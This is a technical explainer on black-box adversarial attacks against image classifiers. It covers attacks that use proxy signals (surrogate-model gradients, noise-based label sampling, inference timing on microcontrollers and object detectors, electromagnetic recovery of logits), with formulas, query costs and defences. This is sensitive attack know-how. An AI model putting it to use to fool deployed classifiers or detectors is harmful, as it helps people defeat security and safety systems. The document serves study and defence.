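# Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Through Correlated Proxy Signals: How They Work and Where They Fail

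## What is a proxy-based black-box attack?

A machine-learning classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, one of a fixed set of labels. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The model under attack is called the target model. If the attacker can inspect its parameters (the numbers set during training), finding such a change is a routine calculation. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot inspect the parameters and has to work with what is visible from outside the model. A proxy-based attack is a black-box attack that runs the same calculation with a substitute for some quantity the attacker lacks. This substitute, called a proxy signal, only has to correlate with the missing quantity.

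The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph, which changed its classification by GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, from "panda" to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). No pixel changed by more than 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, and a person sees no difference. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, still describe most state-of-the-art classifiers as susceptible to such changes.

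Goodfellow and colleagues explain that so faint a pattern can matter because many small changes add up. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. Suppose there are n values, the weights have average size m, and the attacker shifts every value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The total then rises by εmn, which grows with the number of values while each change stays invisible. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, and with weights of similar size they would typically move the total by only εm√n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which holds about 150,000 values, that is nearly 390 times less. The attacker therefore needs to know which way to shift each value.

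### The attack as an optimisation problem

That knowledge comes from the loss and its gradient. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label: a probability of 0.99 makes a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 makes a loss of about 4.6. The gradient is the list of slopes that says how the loss changes as each part of the input changes. The attacker also fixes a perturbation budget ε, the largest change to the input that the attack may make. Write θ for the model's parameters, x for the input, y for its correct label and δ for the change. The attack is then

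$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. Other measures of size, such as ordinary Euclidean length, work as well. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack in this form, as the inner half of a larger problem whose outer half is training a model to withstand it.

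The crudest solution takes one step. It moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its slope:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

On a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, this single step at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping the result within the budget. Mądry and colleagues, who recommend this method, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. An attacker with the gradient can therefore expect to do about as well as gradient methods allow. The same researchers also found adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so an accurate gradient taken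 only at the start is less useful than one recomputed at every step.

The formula above is for an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a label t and minimises L(θ, x+δ, t) instead.

### What the attacker may be missing

The calculation has three ingredients: a label that defines the loss, a way to read the loss, and a gradient to follow.

The attacker's need for the true label y is easy to overlook. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, that these attacks define success against the true label and that their evaluations start from inputs the model already classifies correctly. An attacker can label a photograph by looking at it, but may not know the true label of a burst of radio signal or an input that has to be altered in transit. A targeted attack avoids this problem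 because it uses the attacker's chosen label t in place of y.

Whether the attacker can read the loss and its gradient depends on access to the model.

In the white-box setting the attacker has the parameters and can compute both exactly. Only the label has to come from elsewhere.

In the score-based setting, the attacker can send inputs, called queries, to the target model and observe responses that include confidence scores. The attacker can compute the loss from the score for y but does not receive the gradient.

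In the hard-label setting, the attacker doesn't see the scores either, and each query returns only the top answer. Suya and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition tool that reports match or no match. The attacker can no longer compute the loss or the gradient, and the top answer is a poor guide to either. Its slope is zero nearly everywhere, because it changes only when the image crosses a decision boundary, the border between regions that the model assigns to different labels.

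An attacker who cannot query the target model cannot check whether an attempt has worked. For example, someone may write malware to evade a victim's detector without having access to that detector.

Real systems do not always fit these descriptions. Some return scores for only the top few labels. An attacker may also have partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its parameters. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a range of such cases as "gray-box" in its taxonomy of attacks, which uses the name "decision-based" for the hard-label setting.

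### Proxy signals

A proxy signal is an observable quantity that the attacker uses in place of the label, loss or gradient they lack, because the two are correlated. Four proxy signals recur in the literature.

| Proxy signal | Quantity it replaces | Why the two should correlate |
|---|---|---|
| The label that the target model predicts | The true label | An accurate model is right about most inputs |
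| The running time of a query | The loss, by way of the model's confidence | Some models stop computing early on easy inputs |
| An acknowledgement meant for another party | The loss, cut down to a yes or no | A receiver confirms a message only if it arrived intact |
| The gradient of a surrogate model, which the attacker controls | The target model's gradient | Models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries |

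A proxy is different from an estimate of the target's gradient. In the score-based setting, an attacker can change one pixel slightly, query the target and measure how the score changes. With enough queries and exact scores, this method can approximate the true gradient as closely as needed. A surrogate model's gradient takes no queries to compute once the surrogate exists, but computing it more precisely will not make it the target's gradient. Success therefore depends on the two models being similar enough in the ways that affect the attack.

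### Oracle attacks in cryptography

Cryptographers worked with imperfect signals of this kind long before anyone attacked neural networks. In an oracle attack, the attacker cannot read a secret but can trigger reactions from a system that handles it, and uses each reaction as a yes-or-no answer in a systematic search. Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) describes a famous case. Many protocols pad a message to fill whole blocks before encrypting it, and the receiver checks the padding after decryption. If an error message or an acknowledgement shows whether the padding was valid, an attacker without the key can send altered ciphertexts and learn one bit from each. Because the attacker can recover one byte at a time, an eight-byte block takes about 1,024 tries on average, while guessing all eight bytes together would mean searching 2⁶⁴ possibilities.

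The answers can be noisy. In their 2013 "Lucky Thirteen" attack on TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, AlFardan and Paterson could observe only the arrival times of error messages. They were looking for a difference of a few hundred processor cycles, and network delays varied enough to hide it, so they repeated the measurement many times. The simplest version of the attack took about 2²³ sessions, or some eight million, to recover one block from a machine on the same local network. Adding random delays would have been a poor defence, since an attacker can average them out by taking more samples.

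Even a very weak signal can be enough to break RSA encryption. Alexi, Chor and colleagues (1988) proved in *On the hardness of the least-significant bits* that anyone who can guess the last bit of an encrypted message with odds only slightly better than a coin flip can recover the entire message in a feasible amount of computation. They meant this as reassurance that the last bit is safe if RSA is hard to break, but the theorem also gives an attacker who already has a weak signal a way to amplify it.

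RSA's algebra lets an attacker ask the same question in many disguised forms, so that the wrong answers average out. Neural networks don't guarantee this, which limits the analogy with machine learning. A proxy that points the wrong way for a certain image may keep doing so however often the attacker consults it.

### Surrogates and queries, 2016 to 2018

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an attacker who sees only the labels that the target model returns, "in a manner analog to a cryptographic oracle". Earlier attacks had needed either the target's parameters or a large labelled training set. The new attack relied on transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example made on a surrogate model also fools the target. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that one adversarial example often fools several networks,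 even those with different architectures or training data.

Papernot and colleagues began building the surrogate with very few inputs, such as ten images of each digit for a model that reads digits. They queried the target for labels and trained the surrogate on them. Then they shifted each input along the directions in which the surrogate's output was changing, where extra labels are most useful for locating the target's decision boundary. They queried the target with these new inputs and retrained the surrogate. When they used random noise as queries instead, the surrogates failed to learn. After training the surrogate, they used ordinary gradient methods to compute adversarial examples on it and sent those to the target.

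They tested this on models they had trained through three companies' online services, which hid the architecture from them as well. The model hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. The team also measured a correlation between the surrogates' gradients and the target's, which they offered as an intuition for why the attack works. A follow-up in the same year, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), tested other kinds of model. Neural networks and logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) could both serve as surrogates for every type it studied except decision trees.

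Surrogates did less well when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cite this as the reason why others had turned to measuring the gradient directly. A 2017 method by Chen and colleagues did so pixel by pixel, from changes in the scores. For targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, which sort photographs into a thousand categories, the existing methods needed on the order of millions of queries. Ilyas and colleagues cut the number by probing in random directions that change all the pixels at once:

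$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\,\big[P(t \mid x+\sigma u_i) - P(t \mid x-\sigma u_i)\big]$$

Each $u_i$ is a pattern of random noise, σ sets its strength, and P(t | ·) is the probability that the target model assigns to the attacker's chosen label. Patterns that raise this probability get more weight in the average, so the average tends to point towards the true gradient. With ε = 0.05, the attack fooled the target within the budget on 99.2% of attempted inputs (the attack success rate), and the median attack took 11,550 queries.

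For the hard-label setting, the same team built a proxy by adding random noise to many copies of the current image and recording how often the target model still returned the label they wanted. An image well inside that label's region keeps the label under noise more often than one near the edge, so the share of copies that keep it can serve as "a proxy for classification score". The attack then tries to increase this share as if it were the probability. It succeeded on 90% of the 100 images they tried, with a median of 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times as many as it needed with scores. The Boundary Attack of Wieland Brendel and colleagues, from the same period, follows a random walk along the decision boundary, rejects the steps that fail, and uses no proxy for the score.

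Attacks now need fewer queries, though estimates differ. NIST says recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000, while Lee and colleagues say attacks that use only the model's output labels need tens of thousands. These figures need not conflict, because the number of queries depends heavily on the method, the budget and whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

### Poisoning and model theft

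All of these attacks are what NIST calls evasion attacks, which target a trained model without changing it. Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data to make the model itself faulty. The attacker may then never need to craft a deceptive input.

Model theft, or model extraction, is more similar to a proxy-based attack. The attacker queries the target to copy its parameters or behaviour, perhaps to avoid paying for it. A surrogate model can look like a stolen copy, but Papernot and colleagues said explicitly that they did not choose their queries to make the surrogate accurate. They wanted its decision boundaries to resemble the target's, using as few labels as possible, even if it was a mediocre classifier. The two attacks still overlap. NIST observes that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, and an attacker who has the parameters can use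 exact gradients to attack the original model.

NIST's taxonomy also lists running time and power use as targets of attack. An energy-latency attack does its damage by feeding a model inputs that make it run slowly or use more energy. In a proxy-based attack, the attacker only needs to measure the delay, which serves as a side channel, a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals something about its internal values.

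## How good must a proxy be?

A proxy can be useful even when its direction is almost at right angles to the target's true gradient, because in an input with many thousands of values, nearly every other direction is worse.

### The gain from one step

Write g for the target model's true gradient at the input x. For a small enough change δ, the loss behaves almost like a linear function:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta$$

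The product g·δ multiplies the change to each pixel by the slope for that pixel and adds up the results. Suppose the perturbation budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, and the attacker spends it on one step of length ε in a proxy's direction. The loss then rises by about

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta$$

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and θ is the angle between the gradient and the proxy. The cosine is called the gradient alignment. It is 1 if the two directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the step would lower the loss. An attacker who has the true gradient gains ε‖g‖, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box gain that the proxy delivers. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive this ratio for surrogate models. The other factor, ‖g‖, depends only on the target, so a target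 with a steep loss is exposed even to poor proxies.

### The random baseline

A weak proxy has to beat a direction picked at random. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, give a formula for estimates built from random directions. For a single direction and an input of d values, it puts the average absolute cosine at

$$\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big((d+1)/2\big)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

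where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, which gives about 0.002. A proxy with a cosine of 0.05 is 87 degrees away from the true gradient, yet it gains roughly 24 times as much as the random direction. Luck will not close the gap, since the best of a million random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.013, and matching the proxy by combining random directions would take some 590 comparisons.

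Even the figure of 0.002 overstates how useful a random direction is. Because it uses the absolute value, it assumes that the attacker already knows which way to move along each direction. Half of all random directions lower the loss, and the attacker must read the loss at least once to find out whether a given one does. With a proxy whose cosine is reliably positive, the attacker can skip this check.

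The best random search gives extra weight to a surrogate's gradient only when its cosine with the true gradient is above 1/√d, or about 0.0026 for this image size. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, and Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2019), in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, both derive this threshold by optimizing how strongly the search favours the surrogate's gradient.

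### Budgets that limit each pixel

If the budget limits the change to each pixel instead, the one-step sign attack gains ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. An attacker with a proxy uses the proxy's signs, and some of them are wrong. Each correct sign adds its share of the sum and each wrong one subtracts it. If p is the share of the gradient's total magnitude that has the right sign, then

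$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1\,\big(p-(1-p)\big) = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1\,(2p-1)$$

With p = 0.5 the attacker gains nothing. With p = 0.55 the gain is a tenth of the white-box gain, and with p = 0.6 it is a fifth. A proxy with p = 0.45 is as useful as one with p = 0.55 if the attacker knows to reverse every sign.

The share weights each pixel by the size of its slope, so a few steep pixels can outweigh many flat ones. In practice, it may differ only modestly from a plain count of pixels. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019), which presents an attack that searches only for the signs of the slopes, found that their sizes were concentrated around similar values.

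### Why a tenth of the gain can be enough

By this formula, a proxy attack with budget ε raises the loss as much as a white-box attack with budget (2p−1)ε. A proxy with p = 0.55 is therefore good enough whenever a white-box attack would succeed with a tenth of the budget, which is often the case for high-dimensional inputs.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved that, for a wide class of networks before training, the white-box gain (the gain from using the exact gradient) grows with the square root of the number of input values. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that it would grow in proportion to that number, but designers usually give a network smaller starting weights when it has more inputs, which slows the growth. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, the square-root law persisted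 after training and faded under strong regularisation, which penalises a model for reacting too sharply to its input. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as one of 32 by 32, so under this law its white-box gain is seven times as large. A proxy that delivers a seventh of the gain on the larger image would then do as much damage as the exact gradient does on the smaller one.

Experiments with deliberately corrupted gradients support this. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, kept the true gradient's signs for a randomly chosen 20% of the values in an image and set the rest at random. About half of the random signs are correct, so p is about 0.6. One step with ε = 0.05 still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. By the formula, that step was about as effective as a step with ε = 0.01 and every sign correct. Al-Dujaili and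 O'Reilly repeated the test on models for three image collections, but kept the signs of the steepest 30% of values. The models misclassified about 70% of the images in each collection. The steepest values carry more than 30% of the gradient's magnitude, so this proxy was better than the 30% figure suggests.

The part of a proxy's step at right angles to the gradient is mostly wasted, but it need not do much harm. Fawzi (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly withstand random noise much better than worst-case changes, and that their robustness to partly random changes falls in between.

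A proxy that achieves a tenth of the possible increase in the target's loss does less damage when the target's gradients are smaller, because the possible increase is smaller too. When Demontis and colleagues increased the regularisation of a network that told handwritten 8s from 9s, its gradients shrank and its error rate under attack fell.

### Proxies that are single noisy numbers

Each query gives the attacker a single number, the running time or power use. To find a direction in which to change the input, the attacker tries two candidate changes, takes a reading for each, and keeps the one that seems to have the higher loss.

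Suppose that the expected readings for the two candidates differ by Δ, and that each reading carries independent noise with standard deviation σ. If the attacker averages n readings of each candidate, the difference between the averages has mean Δ and standard deviation σ√(2/n). The better candidate comes out ahead with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. This reaches 95% when the expression in brackets is 1.645, so

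$$n \approx 2\times 1.645^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 5.4\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

| Noise σ relative to the difference Δ | Chance of a correct choice from one reading of each | Readings of each for 95% | Readings of each for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 76% | 6 | 11 |
| 3 times | 59% | 49 | 98 |
| 10 times | 53% | 542 | 1,083 |

An attacker does not always need to choose correctly 95% of the time. Suppose the noise is three times the difference between two candidates, and a wrong choice sets the attack back as far as a right one advances it. Taking 49 readings of each candidate in a single pair gains about 0.9 of a step on average. Taking one reading of each candidate in 49 different pairs gives about 29 right choices and 20 wrong ones, for a net gain of nine steps. A search that can tolerate mistakes therefore does better with few readings per pair and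 more pairs. Reliability matters more when later decisions build on earlier ones, as in Vaudenay's padding attack, where a wrong byte spoils the recovery of the bytes that follow.

The difference Δ also depends on how far apart the candidates are. If the loss is roughly linear, halving that distance halves Δ and quadruples the number of readings needed. Ilyas and colleagues note the same tension when measuring slopes from exact scores, where smaller probes are more accurate in principle but more vulnerable to noise and rounding. Larger probes reduce the effect of noise, but they measure the loss's curvature along with its slope, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues point out.

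All of this assumes that the noise is independent from one measurement to the next. Some errors repeat instead, such as the error from a pattern of pixels that always makes the hardware draw slightly more power.

### Three kinds of correlation

A reported correlation between a proxy and the loss can mean three things, and only two of them help an attacker who wants to alter a given input.

**Correlation across inputs** is measured over different images. If a model runs longer on difficult photographs, running time and loss will correlate over a large collection. Published correlations for power use can be of this kind. Such correlations are little help in predicting which of two nearly identical versions of one photograph has the higher loss.

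A proxy can correlate strongly with the loss across many images and still be too noisy to compare small changes to one image. Suppose each reading equals the loss plus independent noise, and readings have a correlation of 0.9 with the loss over a collection of images. The noise is then about half as large as the spread of losses in the collection. A small change to one image might move its loss by only a hundredth of that spread, so the noise would be about 48 times as large as the difference being measured. Identifying the better of two such candidates 95% of the time would require averaging about 12,700 readings of each.

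A proxy's slopes can also be wrong when its values are nearly right. Take a proxy that equals the loss plus a ripple, 0.01 × sin(1000x), where x is a single input value. It never differs from the loss by more than 0.01, so over a range of inputs the correlation is almost perfect. But the slope of the ripple swings between −10 and 10, which can far exceed the slope of the loss. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) builds a defence on this mismatch between values and slopes. The defence keeps the model's top answer, holds the returned scores close to the true ones, and within those limits turns their gradient as far as it can from the true gradient. The scores contain no randomness, so repeating a query returns the same misleading number.

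The gain formulas measure **correlation across small changes to one input**, that is, whether the proxy rises when a slight change to an image raises the loss on that image. This correlation can be strong even where the correlation across inputs is weak. If every photograph had its own baseline power use, unrelated to its loss, a scatter plot over many photographs would look like noise. But the baseline would cancel in a comparison between two versions of the same photograph, so the attack would work. For surrogate models, researchers measure this local correlation directly as gradient alignment.

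**Correlation along the path of an attack** matters when the attacker takes more than one step, because the true gradient changes direction as the image changes, and a proxy that was right at the start may not be right later. Ilyas and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.9 between the true gradients at successive steps of an attack, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. The previous step's gradient is therefore an excellent proxy for the current one. But if each change in direction were independent of the last, the cosine between gradients ten steps apart would be only about 0.35. Cheng and colleagues found that their surrogate's gradient also became less aligned with the true gradient as the attack went on.

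Over many steps, the kind of error matters as much as its size, and a noisy proxy can be more useful than one that has the same alignment but repeats the same error. Suppose that each step has a cosine of 0.05 with a gradient whose direction stays fixed, and that the errors at different steps are independent. After 400 steps, the useful parts add up to 20 step lengths, while the errors partly cancel and also add up to about 20. The total change then has a cosine of about 0.7 with the gradient. If the proxy makes the same error at every step, nothing cancels and the cosine stays at 0.05.

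### Where the first-order argument stops holding

The gain formulas treat the loss as a straight slope, which is accurate only over short distances. Let M be the greatest rate at which the gradient changes with distance. In the worst case, curvature takes Mε²/2 away from the gain:

$$\Delta L \ge \varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}M\varepsilon^2$$

A step is guaranteed to help only if it is shorter than 2‖g‖cos θ/M. This limit shrinks with the cosine, so an attacker can safely follow a weak proxy for a much shorter distance than the true gradient. The best guaranteed gain from one step is ‖g‖²cos²θ/(2M). Because this gain scales with the square of the cosine, a proxy with a cosine of 0.05 guarantees 1/400 of the gain that the true gradient does, whereas the straight-line formula gives 1/20. If the proxy is also noisy, the attacker needs short steps because of the curvature but long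 ones because of the noise.

How much curvature matters depends on the model and the size of the change to the input. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms could dominate for changes of realistic size, but the linear term dominated in their experiments. Demontis and colleagues expect the linear approximation to hold for larger changes too if the model is strongly regularised.

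*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, by Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020), contains a more direct test. Their attack follows a surrogate's gradient and, when a step lowers the target's loss, tries the opposite step. If the loss were linear, the opposite step would always raise it. Under a Euclidean budget, on four models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, it did so only 60% to 69% of the time in untargeted attacks and 47% to 53% in targeted ones. Each step was a tenth of the budget long. Trimming the image back to the budget after each step may explain some of the failures, but in a large share of cases neither direction helped, which the first-order formula rules out.

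The formula is also no use where the slope is zero, because a small step there changes nothing the attacker can observe, however many readings they take. The slope is nearly always zero for the top answer in the hard-label setting, and for a running time that depends on a few fixed stopping points.

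## Can running time or power use stand in for confidence?

Running time can stand in for a model's confidence when the amount of work the hardware does depends on what the model detects in the input. Researchers have exploited this on small microcontrollers and on an object detector. An attacker can recover the scores themselves from recordings of a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Total power use is a poorer substitute because it can show which pixels matter most, but not whether to make them lighter or darker.

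An attacker who times a query measures the loss only indirectly. The time depends on some intermediate quantity, such as the number of active units in a network, and the loss also depends on that quantity. If time and loss are related only through this quantity, and both relations are roughly linear, the two correlations multiply. For example, a correlation of 0.9 between time and the intermediate quantity and 0.5 between that quantity and the loss would give a correlation of 0.45 between time and loss, and more precise timing could raise only the 0.9.

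### Active units on a microcontroller

Each unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A unit with a positive sum is called active. Simple code for ReLU contains a branch, and the two sides of a branch need not take equally long. On the ARM Cortex-M4, a small processor for embedded devices, an active unit can take two clock cycles longer than an inactive one. The processor handles the units one after another, so if a of n units are active, the activation functions take

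$$T = n\,t_0 + a\,(t_1 - t_0)$$

where $t_0$ is the time for an inactive unit and $t_1$ the time for an active one. The total rises in a straight line with the number of active units.

Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino (2021) used this difference in *Timing Black-Box Attacks* to attack devices that encrypt their model and return only a label. They first tested whether more active units mean less confidence. In a simulation, they forced randomly chosen units to be active or inactive in the first layer of a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The average probability of the correct label fell whether the number of active units went up or down, but it fell more when the number went up. An attacker who seeks longer running times is therefore relying on a statistical tendency, and extra active units could instead support the correct label for a particular image.

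The attack tests each pixel separately. It raises the pixel by ε, lowers it by ε, times the network on both versions and keeps the slower one. It then applies all the chosen changes at once. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this takes 1,568 queries for each value of ε. The team started at 0.05 and went up in steps of 0.05 until the network made a mistake, so an attack that succeeds at 0.15 takes 4,704 queries.

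Across 1,000 MNIST images, the attack needed an average ε of 0.16, against 0.35 for random noise. On a second microcontroller, with a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the averages were 0.26 and 0.44. Random noise is a weak baseline, and the team did not run a label-only attack on its own devices, though it cites figures of 23,000 to 300,000 queries for such attacks on MNIST. The experiment therefore does not show how much timing adds to the label that the attacker already has.

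Two experiments give good evidence that the advantage came from timing. With the sigmoid, an older activation function, active units tend to finish sooner than inactive ones. When Nakai and colleagues switched to it, choosing the faster version of each pixel worked better than choosing the slower one, as the explanation predicts. They also added two dummy instructions to the shorter side of the branch in the ReLU code, so that both sides took the same time. On ten sample digits, the average ε that the attack needed then rose from 0.135 to 0.38, which was worse than the 0.27 for random noise. Some timing differences evidently remained, and they suspect these came from preprocessing or multiplication, but the differences were not usefully related to the loss.

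This defence is almost free. It adds 56 bytes of code and at most about two microseconds, or 0.001% of the total processing time.

The same figures raise a doubt about the measurements. If two microseconds is 0.001% of the total, one query takes about 0.2 seconds. Switching on a single unit changes that by two cycles, or about 17 nanoseconds at the chip's speed of 120 MHz. That is one part in 12 million. The team timed the queries with a Python program on a computer connected to the chip by a serial link, and the published algorithm takes only one reading of each version. If the readings had varied by even a microsecond, the team would have needed nearly 20,000 readings of each version to detect a difference of one active unit. The task would be easier if changing one pixel switched several units, as it may. Still, the paper reports no noise level, and it is hard to see how single readings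 were enough. The sigmoid and constant-time tests make a real signal likely, but a replication with reported noise would make the result much more convincing.

The advantage disappeared on hardware built for neural networks. On a Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor (GPU), and on Google's Coral Edge TPU, a dedicated accelerator, the attack needed about the same ε as random noise. Nakai and colleagues attribute this to parallel processing. If all the units in a layer run at once, the layer takes as long as its slowest unit, so one active unit can set that time.

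However, parallel hardware does not always remove the signal. Some designs skip the work for inactive units, so the running time again depends on how many units are active. Nakai and colleagues say that skipping this work made processing 1.4 times faster in one design. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of such leaks, describes a timing attack on networks that skip multiplications by zero, in which the attacker used the running time to predict which label the network would choose.

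### Merging boxes in an object detector

The timing differences in an object detector can be much larger, because they come from its algorithm and not from a few processor cycles. A detector such as YOLOv3 first runs a neural network that proposes many rectangular boxes, each with a confidence score, and then discards the boxes that score below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so a second step, called non-maximum suppression, removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the boxes that are left.

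If B boxes belonging to o objects reach this step, merging them takes roughly o × B comparisons. When the network recognises an object with confidence, more boxes tend to be above the threshold, so the merging takes longer. The network itself takes about the same time for every image of a given size.

In *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the number of boxes and the merging time on images that each contained a single object. Rank correlation compares the order of two quantities, not their exact values. They then amplified the signal by tiling copies of the image into a larger one. If one object has b boxes, k copies have k objects and kb boxes, so merging takes about k²b comparisons. A 3×3 grid should therefore multiply the effect of each original box by 81, and a 7×7 grid by 2,401. The measured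 correlation rose to 0.86 with the 3×3 grid and 0.90 with the 7×7 grid.

That is a small improvement for so much amplification. If a fixed amount of timing noise had caused the scatter in the original measurements, an 81-fold stronger signal would have pushed the correlation almost to 1. Most of the scatter must come from something that grows with the signal. For example, boxes of different sizes take different times to compare, and the detector did not always find the object in every copy. Repeating a query would not average such errors away, though they may partly cancel between two versions of the same image.

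There is less evidence linking time to confidence itself. Biton and colleagues plotted the two for 12 images, each repeated 140 times, and found a strong relationship. Like the correlations above, this relationship is across different images. A slight change to one image may change the confidence without moving any box across the threshold, in which case the merging time stays the same.

Their attack gets around this by making fairly large random changes. At each step it adds random noise to the image to produce 20 versions, tiles each version and times the detector on it. It then combines the noise patterns, giving more weight to those that changed the time most and reversing those that made it longer. It moves the image in the resulting direction and stops when the detector no longer finds the object. The method is like estimating a gradient from scores, but it uses time instead.

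Biton and colleagues compared the attack with a label-only version on 280 photographs. The timing version needed significantly smaller changes, though they show this result as a curve and don't give an average. It also did better on images where the detector found more of the tiled copies, which is where the timing signal should be strongest.

The comparison probably makes timing look more valuable than it is. The label-only version gives every noise pattern a weight of the same size, positive if the object disappeared and negative if it did not. At the start of an attack, the detector usually finds the object in all 20 versions, so all the weights are equal and combining the patterns gives another random direction. The attack therefore moves randomly until it happens to come close to the decision boundary. Methods such as the Boundary Attack make better use of labels, and Biton and colleagues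 did not test their attack against one.

An attacker connecting over a network can measure only the total response time. To estimate the merging time, Biton and colleagues sent all-black images of different sizes. These contain no objects to merge, so their response times show how long the network takes for each size, which can be subtracted from the total. Over a web connection, the correlation between the estimated merging time and the number of boxes was only slightly lower than in local measurements. They report this comparison only for the correlation, not for the complete attack.

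Constant-time code is a poor defence here, unlike the two dummy instructions on the microcontroller. To hide the number of boxes, the detector would have to spend the worst-case time on every image, which Biton and colleagues say can be minutes or even hours. In their separate experiment with five-by-five grids, merging took more than 75 seconds for some images. Random delays would need to be about as large as the variation they hide. Faster, parallel merging would make the leak smaller. Detectors that output one box per object have no merging step to time, and Biton and colleagues point to recent ones that perform as well as detectors that merge boxes.

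The slow merging step also slows the attacker down. Each search iteration takes 21 queries, and each query is a large image full of repeated objects, designed to be slow to process.

Biton and colleagues also suggest networks with early exits as a future target. Such a network stops computing once it is confident enough, but it can stop only at a few fixed points, so most small changes to an image would not affect its running time.

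### Recovering the scores from electromagnetic emissions

A chip's electromagnetic emissions change with the values it is processing. An attacker who records them at high resolution can examine the moment when the processor handles the scores, rather than relying on a single total for the whole computation.

Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues (2023), in *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, did this with a digit classifier on a microcontroller. They targeted the softmax, the last step in most classifiers, which turns raw scores called logits into probabilities. The chip's software library starts this step by finding the largest logit. It loads each one from memory and compares it with the highest so far, and the chip's emissions at that moment depend on the loaded value. Each logit was an 8-bit number, so the attacker only had to decide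 which of 256 values it was.

The attacker learns to do this on an open copy of the device, which has the same chip and software library but is fully under the attacker's control. The team recorded 1.9 million traces on such a copy, each with known logits, and trained a neural network to recognise the values. A working classifier produces many low logits and few high ones, so they changed the library's code on the copy to make all values come up equally often. The trained network could recover all ten logits of an unknown input from five recordings of the same query. Simpler statistical methods did worse. One that assumed the emissions followed a bell curve had an average success rate of about 66% after 11 recordings.

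An attacker who has the logits is no longer in the hard-label setting and can use an ordinary score-based attack. The team used the 2017 method by Chen and colleagues, with a limit of 10,000 steps. At five recordings per step, one adversarial example takes at most 50,000 recordings, in addition to the 1.9 million from the copy. The attacker needs to collect those 1.9 million only once for the same hardware and library, because the softmax step is the same whatever network comes before it.

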